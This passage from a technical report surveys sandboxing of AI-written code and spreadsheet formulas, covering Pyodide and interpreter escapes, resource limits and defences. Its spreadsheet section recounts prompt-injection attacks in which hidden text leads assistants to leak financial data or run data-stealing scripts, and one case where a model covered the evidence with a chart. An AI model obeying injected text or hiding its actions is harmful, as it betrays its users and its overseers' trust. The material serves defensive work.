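| 8 September 2026 | CVE-2026-86076 | run code on the host and in the editor | | 8.7 |

The flaw in the new engine scored 8.1, and the worst of the earlier ones scored 9.9 on the same scale. The scores differ because the earlier flaws exposed private data and had effects beyond n8n itself, whereas GitLab's entry for the new one lists no loss of confidentiality and no wider effect. The entry does list a high impact on integrity, since the expression changed something in the host's process. The boundary still failed, but an attacker gained much less than from the earlier flaws.

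The September flaws became public after the default changed. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) states that the code execution it describes does not affect the `vm` engine. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-85165* (2026) describes a flaw whose effects on the host's objects lasted until a restart, but does not specify an engine. The isolate looks like an improvement so far, but it has been the default for only a few months, and fewer people had reason to attack it before that.

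The change also covers only the server. While someone builds a workflow, the browser evaluates expressions to show a preview, and n8n still uses `legacy` there by default. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86076* (2026) shows the risk: an expression one user saved could run JavaScript in another user's browser. Since version 2.41.0, administrators can select an isolated engine for the editor too, and n8n strongly recommends it.

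Isolation slows evaluation. In one run of n8n's own benchmark, published by CodSpeed, transforming a list of 100 items took 1.1 milliseconds of simulated processor time in `legacy` and 5.8 in `vm`. The difference is negligible for most workflows, but it can add up on a busy server that evaluates many expressions. n8n now has an optional shortcut that directly evaluates the simplest expressions, which use only a fixed set of operations such as reading a field or comparing two values. This is an allow-list like those for syntax trees, used only where an allow-list is practical.

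Longer scripts in n8n run in a separate component, the task runner, which had its own sandbox escape in February 2026. According to the advisory reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-JJPJ-P2WH-QF23* (2026), an attacker could take over the whole host in the default setup, where the runner was internal to n8n. The same flaw was less damaging if an administrator had set up the runner externally, though the attacker might still reach other tasks on the runner.

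### Python compiled to WebAssembly

Pyodide is the standard Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format. WebAssembly programs can access only their own memory and the functions that the host gives them. Several developers treated this isolation as the boundary that rexec and pysandbox lacked.

Pyodide usually runs in a web browser, where it works well as a sandbox. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* recommends sending a model's Python code to the user's browser because any harm is then limited to that browser's sandbox. The browser provides much of the protection. Python code can call JavaScript through Pyodide, but JavaScript in a web page cannot read the user's files or start programs.

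JavaScript under Node.js can do both, with all the permissions of the server. If a developer runs Pyodide under Node.js, its memory isolation still works, but the JavaScript functions that Python can reach through the bridge are dangerous. Blocking the bridge by name has the same problem as before, because Pyodide runs full Python, with all the usual links between objects.

Grist, a spreadsheet that uses Python as its formula language, ran into this problem. Its operators could choose among several sandboxes for formulas, including Pyodide on Node.js, which GCVE's *CVE-2026-24002* (2026) says "does not have a useful sandbox barrier". If an operator had chosen that option and a user opened a malicious document, the document could start any program on the server. The record, dated 22 January 2026, gives a severity score of 9.1 and lists no known exploitation.

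Infosecurity Magazine's *Pyodide Sandbox Escape Enables Remote Code Execution in Grist-Core* credits the discovery to Cyera Research Labs and notes that Grist's users include France's public sector and more than 1,000 higher-education organisations. Only those that had selected Pyodide were exposed, and their number is unclear.

Grist's fix, in version 1.7.9, keeps Pyodide but runs it under Deno, a JavaScript runtime that blocks access to files, the network and other programs unless the operator grants it. Anyone who couldn't upgrade could switch to the option based on gVisor, a user-space kernel that also confines the code from outside the Python interpreter.

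How much Deno helps depends on how narrow its permissions are. Pydantic, a company that makes Python tools, published mcp-run-python, which let agents run Python in Pyodide. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25905* (2026) reports that the tool did not isolate Pyodide from the surrounding JavaScript, so code from a user or a model could tamper with that JavaScript. The tool used Deno, but *CVE-2026-25904* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that the permissions were wide enough for the Python code to contact other services on the same machine. This second flaw has a moderate severity score of 5.8. Pydantic has archived the project, and INCIBE considers a fix unlikely.

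The AI company Cohere's Terrarium, a platform for running untrusted Python, also ran Pyodide on Node.js. CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) explains the flaw, CVE-2026-5752. Terrarium gave the Python code an imitation of a browser object. Because the imitation was an ordinary JavaScript object, it inherited links to the host's standard objects, and sandboxed code could follow them into Node.js.

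The code could then run commands as root, the account with full control, inside Terrarium's container. The container still separated the attacker from the host machine, but CERT/CC warned that an attacker might escape it too and, even without escaping, could reach databases and other services on its network. Cohere released a patch as version 1.0.1 and archived the project, so it will not patch any flaws found later.

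Cyera's *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes*, presented in August 2026, reviews seven products that had relied on Pyodide in this way, including n8n, Grist, smolagents and LangChain's sandbox. The developers had commonly blocked the Python modules for operating-system functions, for starting programs and for calling JavaScript. In all seven products, these restrictions did not cover everything the embedded interpreter could do. The cases probably differ in seriousness, since the seven also include cibuildwheel, a tool for building Python packages, whose users mostly run code they already trust.

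### Interpreters built without the dangerous parts

A developer can also write a new interpreter and leave the dangerous functions out. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, includes one in smolagents, its framework for agents that act by writing Python. This interpreter, the local executor, parses the model's code into a syntax tree and carries out each operation itself. It blocks any import the developer has not listed and stops after a set number of operations.

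Hugging Face's guide to the framework claims a significant improvement on the ordinary Python interpreter but warns that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure. Permitted packages can also do damage. For example, a model allowed to use an image library could fill the disk with large images. For strong isolation, the guide recommends containers or remote sandboxes.

Two vulnerabilities in 2025 showed that the warning was justified. CVE-2025-5120, in version 1.14.0, let code escape the local executor and run commands on the host, and Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.17.0. CVE-2025-9959 followed, because the executor did not fully check the special attribute names that give access to Python's internals. The executor controls each operation, but it runs on ordinary Python and works with ordinary Python objects, so any operation it fails to check can expose the links that defeated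 pysandbox, a weakness that Semantic Kernel's filter shared.

Monty, Pydantic's newer project, goes further by replacing the standard Python interpreter with one written from scratch in Rust, a language whose compiler prevents most memory errors. A value in Monty is therefore linked only to things that Monty contains. According to the package's docs.rs page, *monty*, code can access files, environment variables and the network only through functions that the developer supplies, and Monty starts in microseconds, compared with hundreds of milliseconds for a container.

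The same page calls Monty "experimental" and "not ready for prime time". Monty also covers only part of Python. In February 2026, Willison found in *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly* that it did not yet support class declarations. He didn't think this mattered much for agents, since a model that gets an error message about classes can rewrite the code without them. That seems right for short programs that call a few tools, but less so for analysis that depends on existing libraries.

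With no dangerous functions to find, an attacker has to look for a bug in the interpreter itself. Pydantic offered a bounty to anyone who could read a secret from the machine running Monty. According to Pydantic (2026), somebody broke out less than 48 hours into the first round. Plushcap's *Hack Monty*, a summary of the company's account, reports that Owen Kwan of Veria Labs ran code on the host and read the secret, for which Pydantic paid $5,000. Stanislav Fort of AISLE received $300 for a lesser weakness in Monty's virtual file system. There were 65 submissions in all.

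Pydantic patched the bug and re-examined the `unsafe` code around it. In Rust, `unsafe` marks code where the programmer, not the compiler, is responsible for some of the safety checks. Pydantic's *Hack Monty postmortem* argues that the company uses such code only at critical points, and expresses "more confidence than ever" in Monty as a sandbox. The argument has some force, because a few marked passages are much easier to review than every link between objects in a full Python interpreter. But Pydantic also described Monty as secure by design, and the design did not prevent an escape within two days. Fixing that bug is only modest evidence about whether others remain.

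Pydantic invited a second round of attacks, which opened on 30 May 2026 with a $10,000 bounty and support from Hugging Face and the workflow company Prefect. The third round, which Pydantic's *Hack Monty* described in August, invited people to attack a remote service that gives each connection its own sandboxed worker. Pydantic also sells those workers as a container image, so a customer who doesn't want to depend on the interpreter alone can run it in a separate container, though this loses some of the speed and simplicity that made an in-process sandbox attractive.

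Pyodide is built to run only in a browser or Node.js, which makes it awkward for server software written in Python. In *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, Willison instead ran MicroPython, a small version of Python for microcontrollers, inside WebAssembly. MicroPython includes only part of Python's standard library, and WebAssembly confines it to its own memory. As with Pyodide, the sandbox is only as safe as the functions that the host connects to it.

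## Formulas that an assistant writes into a spreadsheet

An attacker can do much less with a spreadsheet formula than with Python. A formula can't load a library or follow links between objects into the rest of the program. It can still leak a company's private figures, because some spreadsheet functions contact other computers by design. The attacker doesn't need to put a new program on the user's machine or escape the sandbox.

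A formula that requests data from a web service can also send information out of the workbook. For example, a formula that looks up an exchange rate must include the currency's code in the address it requests. If the address contained a revenue forecast instead, whoever ran the service could read the forecast in the server's log, even if the service sent nothing back.

### Functions sorted by effect

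| Effect | Examples | What can go wrong if untrusted text shapes the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | SUM, ordinary arithmetic | The answer is wrong |
| Reference computed at run time | INDIRECT | The formula reads cells that its text does not name |
| Request to an outside address | WEBSERVICE and IMAGE in Excel; IMPORTDATA and IMPORTXML in Google Sheets | Data leaves the workbook inside the address |
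| Call to another program | CALL, Dynamic Data Exchange (DDE) | Code outside the spreadsheet runs |

The finance manager's growth comparison needs only calculation. INDIRECT doesn't send data out of the spreadsheet either, but it makes a formula harder to review. According to Microsoft's *INDIRECT function*, it turns text into a cell reference. If A1 contains the text "C7", `INDIRECT(A1)` returns the contents of C7, and changing A1 makes the same formula read a different cell. A reviewer who sees only the formula can't tell which data it uses.

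WEBSERVICE sends a request to an address on the internet or on a company's internal network. According to Microsoft's *WEBSERVICE function*, the address can be up to 2,048 characters long, which is enough to hold a few hundred words or a small table of projections. IMAGE is easier to overlook because it seems decorative, but like WEBSERVICE it sends a request to a web address, in this case to download the picture it displays in a cell. Microsoft's *Block or unblock external content in Office documents* warns that images can act as web beacons, which send information to an outside server when someone opens a file.

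Excel puts tighter restrictions on the functions that sound most alarming, those that call other programs. CALL runs a procedure from a library of compiled code. According to Microsoft's *CALL function*, it works only on special macro sheets and is not available in Excel for the web. DDE is an older way for applications to exchange data. By default, Excel can use DDE programs that are already running but does not start others.

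### Two assistants with the same flaw

Claude for Excel is an add-in that puts Anthropic's model in a sidebar in Excel. PromptArmor's *CellShock* documents an attack on the add-in's private beta on 18 November 2025. Three months later, the firm reported nearly the same flaw in Ramp's Sheets AI, and the example of the finance manager's workbook is based on that case. Both demonstrations relied on hidden text in imported industry statistics, blue on blue in one and white on white in the other. The assistant inserted a formula that requested an image from the attacker's server and included a summary of the private figures in the request.

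In some tests of Claude for Excel, the model looked at the cell before the image had loaded, concluded that the insertion had failed, and put an ordinary chart over it. By then the request had already gone out, so the model had leaked the data and, without being instructed to, covered up the evidence.

Neither attack needed a programming error in the spreadsheet. By contrast, Mishcon de Reya's *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026) describes CVE-2026-26144, a flaw that let a script hidden in a workbook run when Excel processed the file. Microsoft patched it on 10 March 2026.

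Excel has warnings about outside connections, but they did not appear. PromptArmor lists at least five situations in which Excel shows no warning, such as when the user has marked the file as trusted or, as in the demonstration, created the workbook on their own computer. Several of these depend on where the file came from or what the user agreed to earlier. Relying on those factors makes sense when the danger is a workbook from a stranger, but here the user made the workbook and the assistant added the formula afterwards.

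PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* (May 2026) argues that defences against malicious macros do not apply, because the dangerous content is only text. This is true of the hidden instructions, which a macro blocker would not recognise. If the claim also covers the formula, it is too broad, because Excel's settings can still block the formula's request, and PromptArmor itself advises administrators to use those settings. The same overview notes that hidden text can arrive without a suspicious download. Companies also export tables from customer databases in which outsiders can fill in free-text fields, and some feed incoming emails straight into spreadsheet rows.

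PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI vendors, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. Its demonstrations are still good evidence that the flaws existed, because both vendors changed their products in response. But the demonstrations sent data to PromptArmor's own server, so they are not evidence that criminals have stolen data this way.

According to its *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, PromptArmor reported the flaw to Ramp on 19 February 2026 and followed up twice. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March, explaining that the report had arrived while Ramp was moving between disclosure programmes. Two days later, Ramp said it had fixed the issue. PromptArmor gives no details of the repair. Anthropic's repair, which is better documented, concerned the approval prompt.

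### Asking the user first

Ramp's assistant inserted formulas without asking. Claude for Excel asked first, but its prompt was labeled "Add visualization" and described the action only as setting a cell range. The user had just requested a visualization, so it was sensible to agree. The prompt did not show the formula, which was dangerous because of the address inside it. A harmless image and a malicious one would have produced the same prompt, so even a careful user could not have told them apart.

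Checking afterwards doesn't help much either. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel*, as it stood in June 2026, tells users that Claude highlights its changes and that they can undo them. That helps with a wrong growth rate, but Excel requests the image when the formula enters the cell, and undoing the insertion doesn't retrieve the data already sent.

Anthropic added a red warning that appears before the insertion of a formula that can contact outside addresses, and it shows the whole formula. This is a real improvement, since the user can now see what they are agreeing to. When PromptArmor tested the public beta on 24 November, however, it found two gaps:

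- The warning did not always appear. PromptArmor suspected that a language model decided when to show it. If so, hidden text might influence the check as well as the formula. Ordinary code could make the decision more reliably, by looking for the names of the functions.
- The warning did not display invisible characters, so part of an address could escape the user's notice. A program could refuse any address that contains such characters.

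PromptArmor also suggested that an attacker might use a reputable site that redirects requests elsewhere, so that the user would see a familiar name. It did not demonstrate this, and Microsoft's *IMAGE function* states that Excel blocks redirected addresses, which should prevent the attack at least for images. PromptArmor's later description of the fix does not mention either gap, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has closed them.

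Anthropic had also introduced a new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, which PromptArmor found much more resistant to the hidden text, though not immune. The attack still worked on the older Sonnet 4.5, which users could still choose.

Between October 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic added several functions that fetch outside data to its list of functions that trigger a confirmation, including STOCKHISTORY, which retrieves share prices, and TRANSLATE. The June list also covers references computed at run time, calls to other programs, and functions that report on the system. It puts IMAGE under "File system access", although that function leaked the data over the web. Like any blocklist, the list gives no protection against a dangerous function that nobody has added to it.

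By December 2026 Anthropic's documentation no longer listed the functions. Anthropic now promises a confirmation for any "risky operation", so an administrator can't tell from the documentation whether a particular function requires one. Anthropic still advises using the add-in only with trusted spreadsheets, which would rule out the finance manager's task because the industry table came from outside. Many people will probably ignore this advice, especially as the June page also suggested using Claude to fit imported data into a standard format.

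Even when an approval prompt shows everything, the user has to read a long address and judge whether it contains private figures. Some products request approval too rarely for this check to work. According to PromptArmor, the add-in GPT for Excel and Sheets requests approval once per session and then permits further edits, so the user approves formulas that the assistant hasn't written yet. Asking more often has a drawback too, because people stop reading prompts that they see all day.

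### Removing network functions

An administrator can turn off the functions that contact other computers, so that protection doesn't depend on the user's judgement. In Excel, the settings for linked data types control IMAGE, and the cell shows an error if the picture is blocked. Microsoft's *Manage active content in Office documents* describes separate policies for WEBSERVICE and DDE.

Microsoft's recommended setting for WEBSERVICE disables the function but shows a notification that lets the user turn it back on. A company that wants to keep the function off has to choose a setting without that option. Users could once override an administrator's block by marking a document as trusted, but Microsoft has changed Office so that the administrator's policy takes precedence. Files in a trusted location still open with their active content enabled unless the administrator turns off trusted locations.

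Turning a function off affects everybody, including people who have used it for years to fetch prices or display product photos. The developer of an assistant can instead restrict only the formulas that the assistant writes. The host program can parse each formula before inserting it and refuse any function that is not on an allow-list of calculations, much like the syntax tree check for filters. People could still type a WEBSERVICE formula themselves. This seems the best default for an assistant that mostly does financial modelling, because its formulas rarely need the web.

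The list of allowed functions would have to leave out IMAGE and every other function that makes requests. INDIRECT is harder to decide on because some legitimate spreadsheets use it to switch between scenarios. If the assistant's formulas have no way to send data out, a formula that reads an unexpected cell is mostly a correctness problem, so a developer could reasonably permit INDIRECT.

### Permitting only named addresses

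Companies that need the network functions, for example to bring exchange rates into a weekly report, can permit requests to a few known addresses and refuse the rest. In July 2024, Google introduced such an allow-list for Google Sheets, along with logs of the addresses that spreadsheets use, and gave data exfiltration as a reason (Google, 2024).

According to Google's *Allow only certain external connections for Apps Script and Sheets*, functions in Sheets can send data to any address, or fetch data from any address, unless an administrator sets up a list of permitted ones. The same list covers Apps Script, Google's scripting language for its office applications. An administrator reviews up to six months of logs to find the addresses that people rely on, then enters up to 1,000 of them. An entry permits a page and everything beneath it, and a wildcard can permit all the subdomains of a site.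 A function that tries any other address returns an error. Google offers this control only in certain editions, such as Business Plus and Enterprise Standard.

This control works only in Google's own products, so it could not have stopped the two demonstrations, which took place in Excel and in Ramp's spreadsheet. An equivalent list in those products would have blocked the image request, as long as the attacker's server wasn't on it. Such a list does not check what a request contains, so a permitted site receives whatever the formula puts in the address. A company should therefore list only sites it would trust with its own data, rather than every site whose data is useful. Short, specific entries are safer than a wildcard for the same reason.

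As of April 2024, Google Sheets also asks for the user's consent before IMAGE and the IMPORT functions can contact outside addresses (Poehnelt, 2024). The permission covers all these functions in the spreadsheet, so someone who agreed in order to display a company logo has also allowed any image formula an assistant inserts later. Software that creates spreadsheets through Google's API can set the permission itself without asking anyone.

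If the finance manager's company has removed the network functions, the malicious formula produces an error and the figures stay in the workbook. An address list, if the spreadsheet offers one, also blocks the formula's request but keeps the exchange rates working. An approval prompt protects the figures only if the manager, who is busy with something else, reads the address and becomes suspicious. A prompt is useful as an extra layer, particularly for unusual edits, but it is a poor substitute for either of the other two controls.

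### When the assistant can run scripts

A formula leaks only the data it contains or refers to. In May 2026, PromptArmor described a more serious flaw in ChatGPT for Google Sheets, an OpenAI add-on with over 185,000 downloads in less than a month. The attack also began with hidden text in an imported sheet and a harmless request from the user, but the text led the assistant to run an external script with the permissions the user had granted the add-on.

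According to PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, the script copied the user's financial model to the attacker's server. It then found a link to a budget in the stolen data, copied that workbook too, and continued until it had taken 12 workbooks. Such scripts could also edit the user's workbooks, or cover the add-on's sidebar with an imitation that collected whatever the user typed.

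The add-on was supposed to ask before editing if the user had turned automatic edits off, but the attack worked even then. The stop button didn't help, because scripts that had already started still ran to the end.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to OpenAI on 8 May and received an automated reply. It followed up on 12 and 18 May but had heard nothing more when it published on 25 May. It criticised OpenAI for not documenting that the model could run privileged scripts or that hidden text could manipulate it. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* told users to duplicate important files first and to review formulas and changed cells, but it still did not mention scripts or prompt injection. Reviewing changed cells would not have revealed this theft, since the script could copy a workbook without changing it.

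Administrators can switch the add-on off for their organisation. Google's address list might also limit such an attack, since it covers Apps Script, but PromptArmor does not report testing this. An allow-list of formula functions would not help if the assistant can run a script instead. A developer who adds scripting to a spreadsheet assistant therefore needs a way to contain whole programs.

### Python in Excel

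Excel lets people put Python code in a cell. According to Microsoft's *Data security and Python in Excel*, the code runs in Microsoft's cloud, not on the user's computer. Each workbook's code runs in its own container, which Microsoft destroys after use. The container is isolated by a hypervisor, software that runs virtual machines and keeps them separate.

Inside the container the code has a lot of freedom. It can write to the disk and even run shell commands, though only under an account with few privileges. Microsoft "assumes everything that's run in the container is malicious" and concentrates on what goes in and out:

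- **Input:** The code can read only the data that its formula refers to, either as cells or through a named connection to an outside source. It cannot inspect the workbook's other formulas, its charts or its macros.
- **Connections:** The code has no network access. It also has no user token, the credential that would let it act under the user's account.
- **Output:** The code can return values or images, but not formulas or macros.

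The restriction on output prevents the code from using a formula to get around its lack of a network connection. If the code could return a formula, Excel would evaluate it outside the container, where network functions may be available. Returning a plain value avoids this because Excel only displays it.

The design also relies much less on the user's attention. Excel shows no security warning for Python formulas by default, though an administrator can turn on a prompt or block Python entirely. A workbook from the internet opens in Protected View, a restricted mode in which Excel does not run Python formulas. This is Microsoft's own description, not the result of an independent test, but the design addresses the right dangers.

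Suppose the finance manager's assistant uses Python for the comparison. Its formula refers to two ranges, the company's revenue and the industry's growth figures, and the container receives only those. The code returns either the calculated growth rates or an image of a chart. Drawing the chart doesn't require a web request, so the assistant has no legitimate reason to use the function that caused the leak.

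If the hidden text influences the language model, the damage is smaller than before. The language model chooses which cells the formula refers to, so it could pass the code far more of the confidential figures than the comparison needs. The code could process those figures but couldn't send them anywhere. The code could also return a false comparison. No restriction on the container prevents that, although the manager might notice a growth rate that looks wrong.

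The container does not protect the result once it appears in a cell. The assistant may still be able to write ordinary formulas elsewhere in the same workbook, and these run outside the container. PromptArmor warns that someone could manipulate AI-generated Python in Excel into gathering data for exfiltration, even though the Python code cannot send the data itself. A company that uses Python in Excel therefore still has to block network functions in the workbook's ordinary formulas, or limit them to named addresses.

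## Limits on time, memory and output

Python in Excel cuts code off from the network, but an endless loop can still occupy a processor core there until something stops it. A program can also use up memory quickly. A list that starts with one eight-byte number and doubles in length 30 times takes up more than 8 GB. A model can write either program by mistake, so the host needs limits even when nobody is attacking it.

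### Why the host can't check in advance

The host cannot always tell beforehand which programs would never stop and refuse them. The mathematician Alan Turing's work of 1936 shows that no checker can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose one could. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code. If the checker predicts that the program will stop, the program loops forever, and if the checker predicts an endless loop, the program stops at once, so the checker is wrong either way.

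A checker can still be right about many programs, and every program in a language like CEL eventually stops, but it may take too long to do so. For example, if an n8n workflow matches customers across two lists of 1,000 by comparing every possible pair, it takes 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 steps. If the user adds a third list of 1,000 and compares every combination of three, it takes 1,000,000,000. At an assumed 10 million steps a second, the first comparison takes 0.1 seconds and the second takes 100 seconds.

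By default, n8n stops an expression after 5 seconds, so the first comparison succeeds and the second fails, although their code differs by only one nested loop. Testing on small lists would probably not reveal the problem, because the second comparison takes only 0.1 seconds when each of the three lists has 100 customers.

The host can set a limit and end any program that reaches it, without having to predict whether the program would stop on its own. This will sometimes end a program that was about to finish.

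### Estimating the cost before running

Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, lets users write rules in CEL about which settings it should accept. Its API server, which handles changes to the system, evaluates these rules in its own process, so a slow rule could delay other users' requests.

The Kubernetes documentation describes a "cost unit" that represents processor work. A comparison uses 1 unit, and writing out a list uses a base of 40. Searching text for a pattern uses roughly the length of the pattern times the length of the text. The same expression with the same data always uses the same number of units, however fast or busy the machine is.

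For some settings, when somebody submits an expression, the server estimates the most work it could require and does not store it if the estimate is too high. The server can make this estimate because CEL can loop only over existing collections, but the result also depends on how large those collections can get. Google's *Kubernetes CRD Validation Using CEL* (2023) explains that an expression usually exceeds the limit only if its work grows at least with the square of the data's size and the data has no declared maximum size. The usual fix is to declare one, such as 1,000 customers per list.

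An estimate can also be too high. Red Hat recorded a bug in which the estimator ignored the declared maximum length of fields that hold either a number or text. Its estimates were so high that people couldn't use some reasonable rules until developers fixed the bug.

Kubernetes also counts cost units during evaluation and stops an expression that exceeds its budget. Kubernetes' *package cel* allows 1,000,000 units for one evaluation, or roughly 0.1 seconds, and 10,000,000 for all the rules that apply to one object. That is about 10 million units a second, the same speed as in the customer example. Comparing two lists would use at least the whole budget for one evaluation, and comparing three would take at least 100 times the 10,000,000-unit budget.

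When an expression exceeds a budget of this kind, the work already done is wasted. Some rules check whether a user has a certain permission, and Kubernetes deliberately counts each check heavily against the budget. In a discussion on GitHub, a developer regretted that an expression with 29 such checks would carry out 28 before failing on the last. A contributor who wrote tests for this found that 29 checks did not reach the limit, although by their arithmetic it should have allowed only 28. Developers should therefore test that a limit takes effect where they expect it to.

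### Counting steps while running

The amount of work most Python or JavaScript programs will do is too hard to estimate in advance, but a host can count their steps as they run. Ethereum, a network of computers that all run the same programs and must get the same results, made this method well known. Each operation uses a set amount of a unit called gas. Whoever submits a transaction sets a maximum amount of gas and pays for what the transaction uses. If the gas runs out, the network undoes the transaction's changes but keeps the fee. A time limit would not work there, because a slow computer might stop a program that a fast one had finished.

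Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs outside the browser, has a similar mechanism called fuel. An example in Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* gives each calculation 10,000 units of fuel and tries increasingly large inputs until a calculation runs out. A program given the same input and the same amount of fuel normally stops at the same instruction, so a developer can reproduce the failure.

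Counting slows the program down, so Wasmtime also offers a faster alternative, epochs, which interrupt a program based on elapsed time and slow it by about 10%. With epochs, the same program may stop at different points on different runs, or finish on one run and fail on the next. With either method, the host can end the program, or pause it and decide later whether to resume.

Fuel counts the instructions a WebAssembly program executes, not the memory it uses or the work the host does for it. A program that calls a slow database function in the host uses almost no fuel while it waits. The host can separately count calls to such functions toward a usage limit, as Kubernetes does for permission checks.

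### Stopping a program by the clock

A time limit works for any language and is easy to explain to users. The host starts the code in a separate process and has the kernel end the process if it is still running after a set time.

Elapsed time includes time when the program isn't computing, so a script that normally takes 3 seconds may exceed a 5-second limit on a busy machine. A limit on processor time avoids this problem, but it may not stop a script that is waiting for a reply that never comes, because waiting uses almost no processor time. A host can set both limits and make the elapsed-time limit somewhat longer.

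The timer should run outside the code it has to stop. z-fab, the developer of a small library for building agents, warns that some tools can interfere with the library's timeout by blocking the loop the timer depends on. A timer in a separate program avoids this, but that program has to end every process the code started, because on Linux ending a process does not automatically end its child processes. Stopping code midway can also leave a half-written file, so the host can let the code work on a copy and keep the changes only if the run succeeds.

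### Limits that the kernel enforces

The Linux kernel can put processes into a control group and limit the group's total resource use. Containers rely on this feature. Limits on disk space usually come from the file system instead.

| Resource | What happens at the limit | What the limit misses |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The kernel ends a process in the group | A program can stay just below the limit indefinitely |
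| Processor share | The kernel makes the group wait its turn | An endless loop runs more slowly but never stops |
| Number of processes | The kernel refuses to start another | A single process can still use all the group's memory |
| Disk space | The next write fails | Many tiny files can use up the file system's records first |

The limit on processes is easy to forget. Without it, a program that keeps starting copies of itself can use up all the processes the kernel allows. An administrator may then be unable to start a tool to stop it.

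File counts need attention for a similar reason. *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists the limits for Amazon's cloud service for running agents. An agent's session can store up to 1 GB, and a separate limit on the records that describe files allows roughly 100,000 to 200,000 files.

Code that exceeds a memory limit can cause other code to fail too. In n8n, each sandbox may use 128 MiB by default, and an expression that needs more fails with an error. With the isolated `vm` engine, according to n8n, later expressions in the same workflow run that need the engine also fail. The user may therefore see errors in several steps when only one used too much memory.

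### Limits on the total

A limit on each sandbox does not limit how much all the sandboxes use together. If 50 n8n sandboxes each use the permitted 128 MiB, they take up 6,400 MiB, which can exhaust a small server even though no sandbox has exceeded its limit. n8n's pool setting determines how many sandboxes it keeps ready, one by default, and n8n states that this setting does not limit how many can exist at once.

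The host therefore also needs to limit concurrency, the number of sandboxes that may run at the same time. A server with 2,048 MiB available for expressions can safely run 16 of these sandboxes. When all 16 are busy, new requests wait in a queue.

The queue needs limits too. If every expression runs for the full 5 seconds, 16 sandboxes take about 50 seconds to work through 160 waiting requests. By then, the last user may have given up, or made the queue longer by trying again. It's usually better to refuse new requests when the queue is full and to drop queued requests whose users have stopped waiting. A separate limit for each user prevents one person's runaway agent from filling the queue.

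Idle sandboxes also count towards these limits. By default, n8n usually reserves a sandbox at the start of a workflow run, whether or not any expression needs one, though administrators can now change this. AWS's troubleshooting guide describes a similar problem, in which idle sessions that the service has not released use up a customer's session quota. An idle timeout releases such sessions automatically.

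### What the hosted tools allow

Developers who don't want to set this up themselves can use a code tool hosted by an AI company. The limits in the table come from the AWS quotas, OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, Anthropic's *Code execution tool* and Google's *การเรียกใช้โค้ด*, the Thai edition of its guide to running code with Gemini models. A dash means the guide gives no figure.

| Limit | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | AWS |
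|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1 GB, or 4, 16 or 64 GB at extra cost | 5 GiB | – | 8 GB |
| Processors | – | 1 | – | 2 virtual |
| Disk | – | 5 GiB | – | 10 GB |
| Time for one run | – | 90 seconds for some Python code | 30 seconds | 15 minutes, or 8 hours in the background |
| Life of a session | ends after 20 minutes without use | 30 days from creation | – | up to 8 hours |
| Data in or out | – | – | input files must fit in the model's prompt | 100 MB per request or response |
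| Rate or concurrency | 100 requests a minute per organisation | – | – | 1,000 sessions at once per account |

Anthropic's 90-second limit applies to each block of Python in programmatic tool calling, where the model's code calls other tools. Anthropic also sets a maximum for any call to the code tool but doesn't publish the figure.

If these services also ran 10 million steps a second, the three-list comparison would take 100 seconds. That is too long for Google's tool or for one block of Python in Anthropic's, but well within the 15 minutes that AWS allows. Code that works on one service may therefore fail when a developer moves the agent to another.

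Session limits differ just as much. OpenAI discards everything in a container after 20 minutes without use, so developers have to download any files before then. Anthropic saves the state of an idle container after about 5 minutes and can restore it within the 30 days. AWS's *Session management* gave a default of 15 minutes in September 2025, when the service was still in preview. Google Cloud's *Code Execution*, a separate product, keeps a sandbox's state for up to 14 days. Long sessions are convenient for work that continues the next day, but they preserve anything harmful that earlier code left in the sandbox.

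### Output, retries and spending

Code that stays within its limits on time and memory can still print too much, and its output makes every later prompt longer. AWS advises limiting this growth because the customer pays for every token (a word or piece of a word) on each call. If code prints 50,000 tokens and the agent takes another 20 steps, the model processes 1,000,000 extra tokens.

A host can return only the beginning and end of a long output, state how much it left out, and save the rest in a file that the model can search. Without that statement, a model that sees 200 rows may treat them as the whole table. Results meant for the user don't have to go through the model. Anthropic, for example, collects files from a designated output folder and gives the developer an identifier for each, without adding the list of files to the model's prompt.

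Each retry can use as much time, memory and output as the limits allow for a single run. OpenAI's models can rewrite and rerun failed code until it succeeds, which OpenAI presents as a useful feature. Google lets the model regenerate its code up to 5 times after an error. Retrying works well for a misspelled column name, but the three-list comparison won't finish within 5 seconds on any attempt unless the model changes its method.

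Limits on the whole run stop loops that no limit on a single call would stop. AWS's managed agents stop by default after 75 cycles of reasoning and action, or after an hour, according to its *Observability and cost controls*. If an agent used all 75 cycles to retry an expression that times out after 5 seconds, it would waste more than six minutes of computing time and 75 calls to the model.

The right limits depend on the task. Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, trained agents on short file-handling tasks with 6 steps and a 10-second timeout. A coding assistant that has to understand a large program and run its tests would need many more steps and a longer timeout.

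A limit on steps doesn't directly limit spending, since one step can process a very long prompt. AWS offers a token budget for each run, but it is off by default. The z-fab library can stop an agent when its cost reaches a set dollar amount, but if the library has no price for the model, it logs a warning and does not enforce the limit. Developers who rely on this setting should check that it works for their model, especially after switching to a new one.

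AWS also recommends throttling, which slows requests down, when a service is busy for a long time, and a cutoff, which ends the session, when a single session is out of control. This seems right, because a cutoff during a busy period would interrupt people doing ordinary work, and throttling a runaway agent would slow its waste of money without stopping it.

### Errors that the model can use

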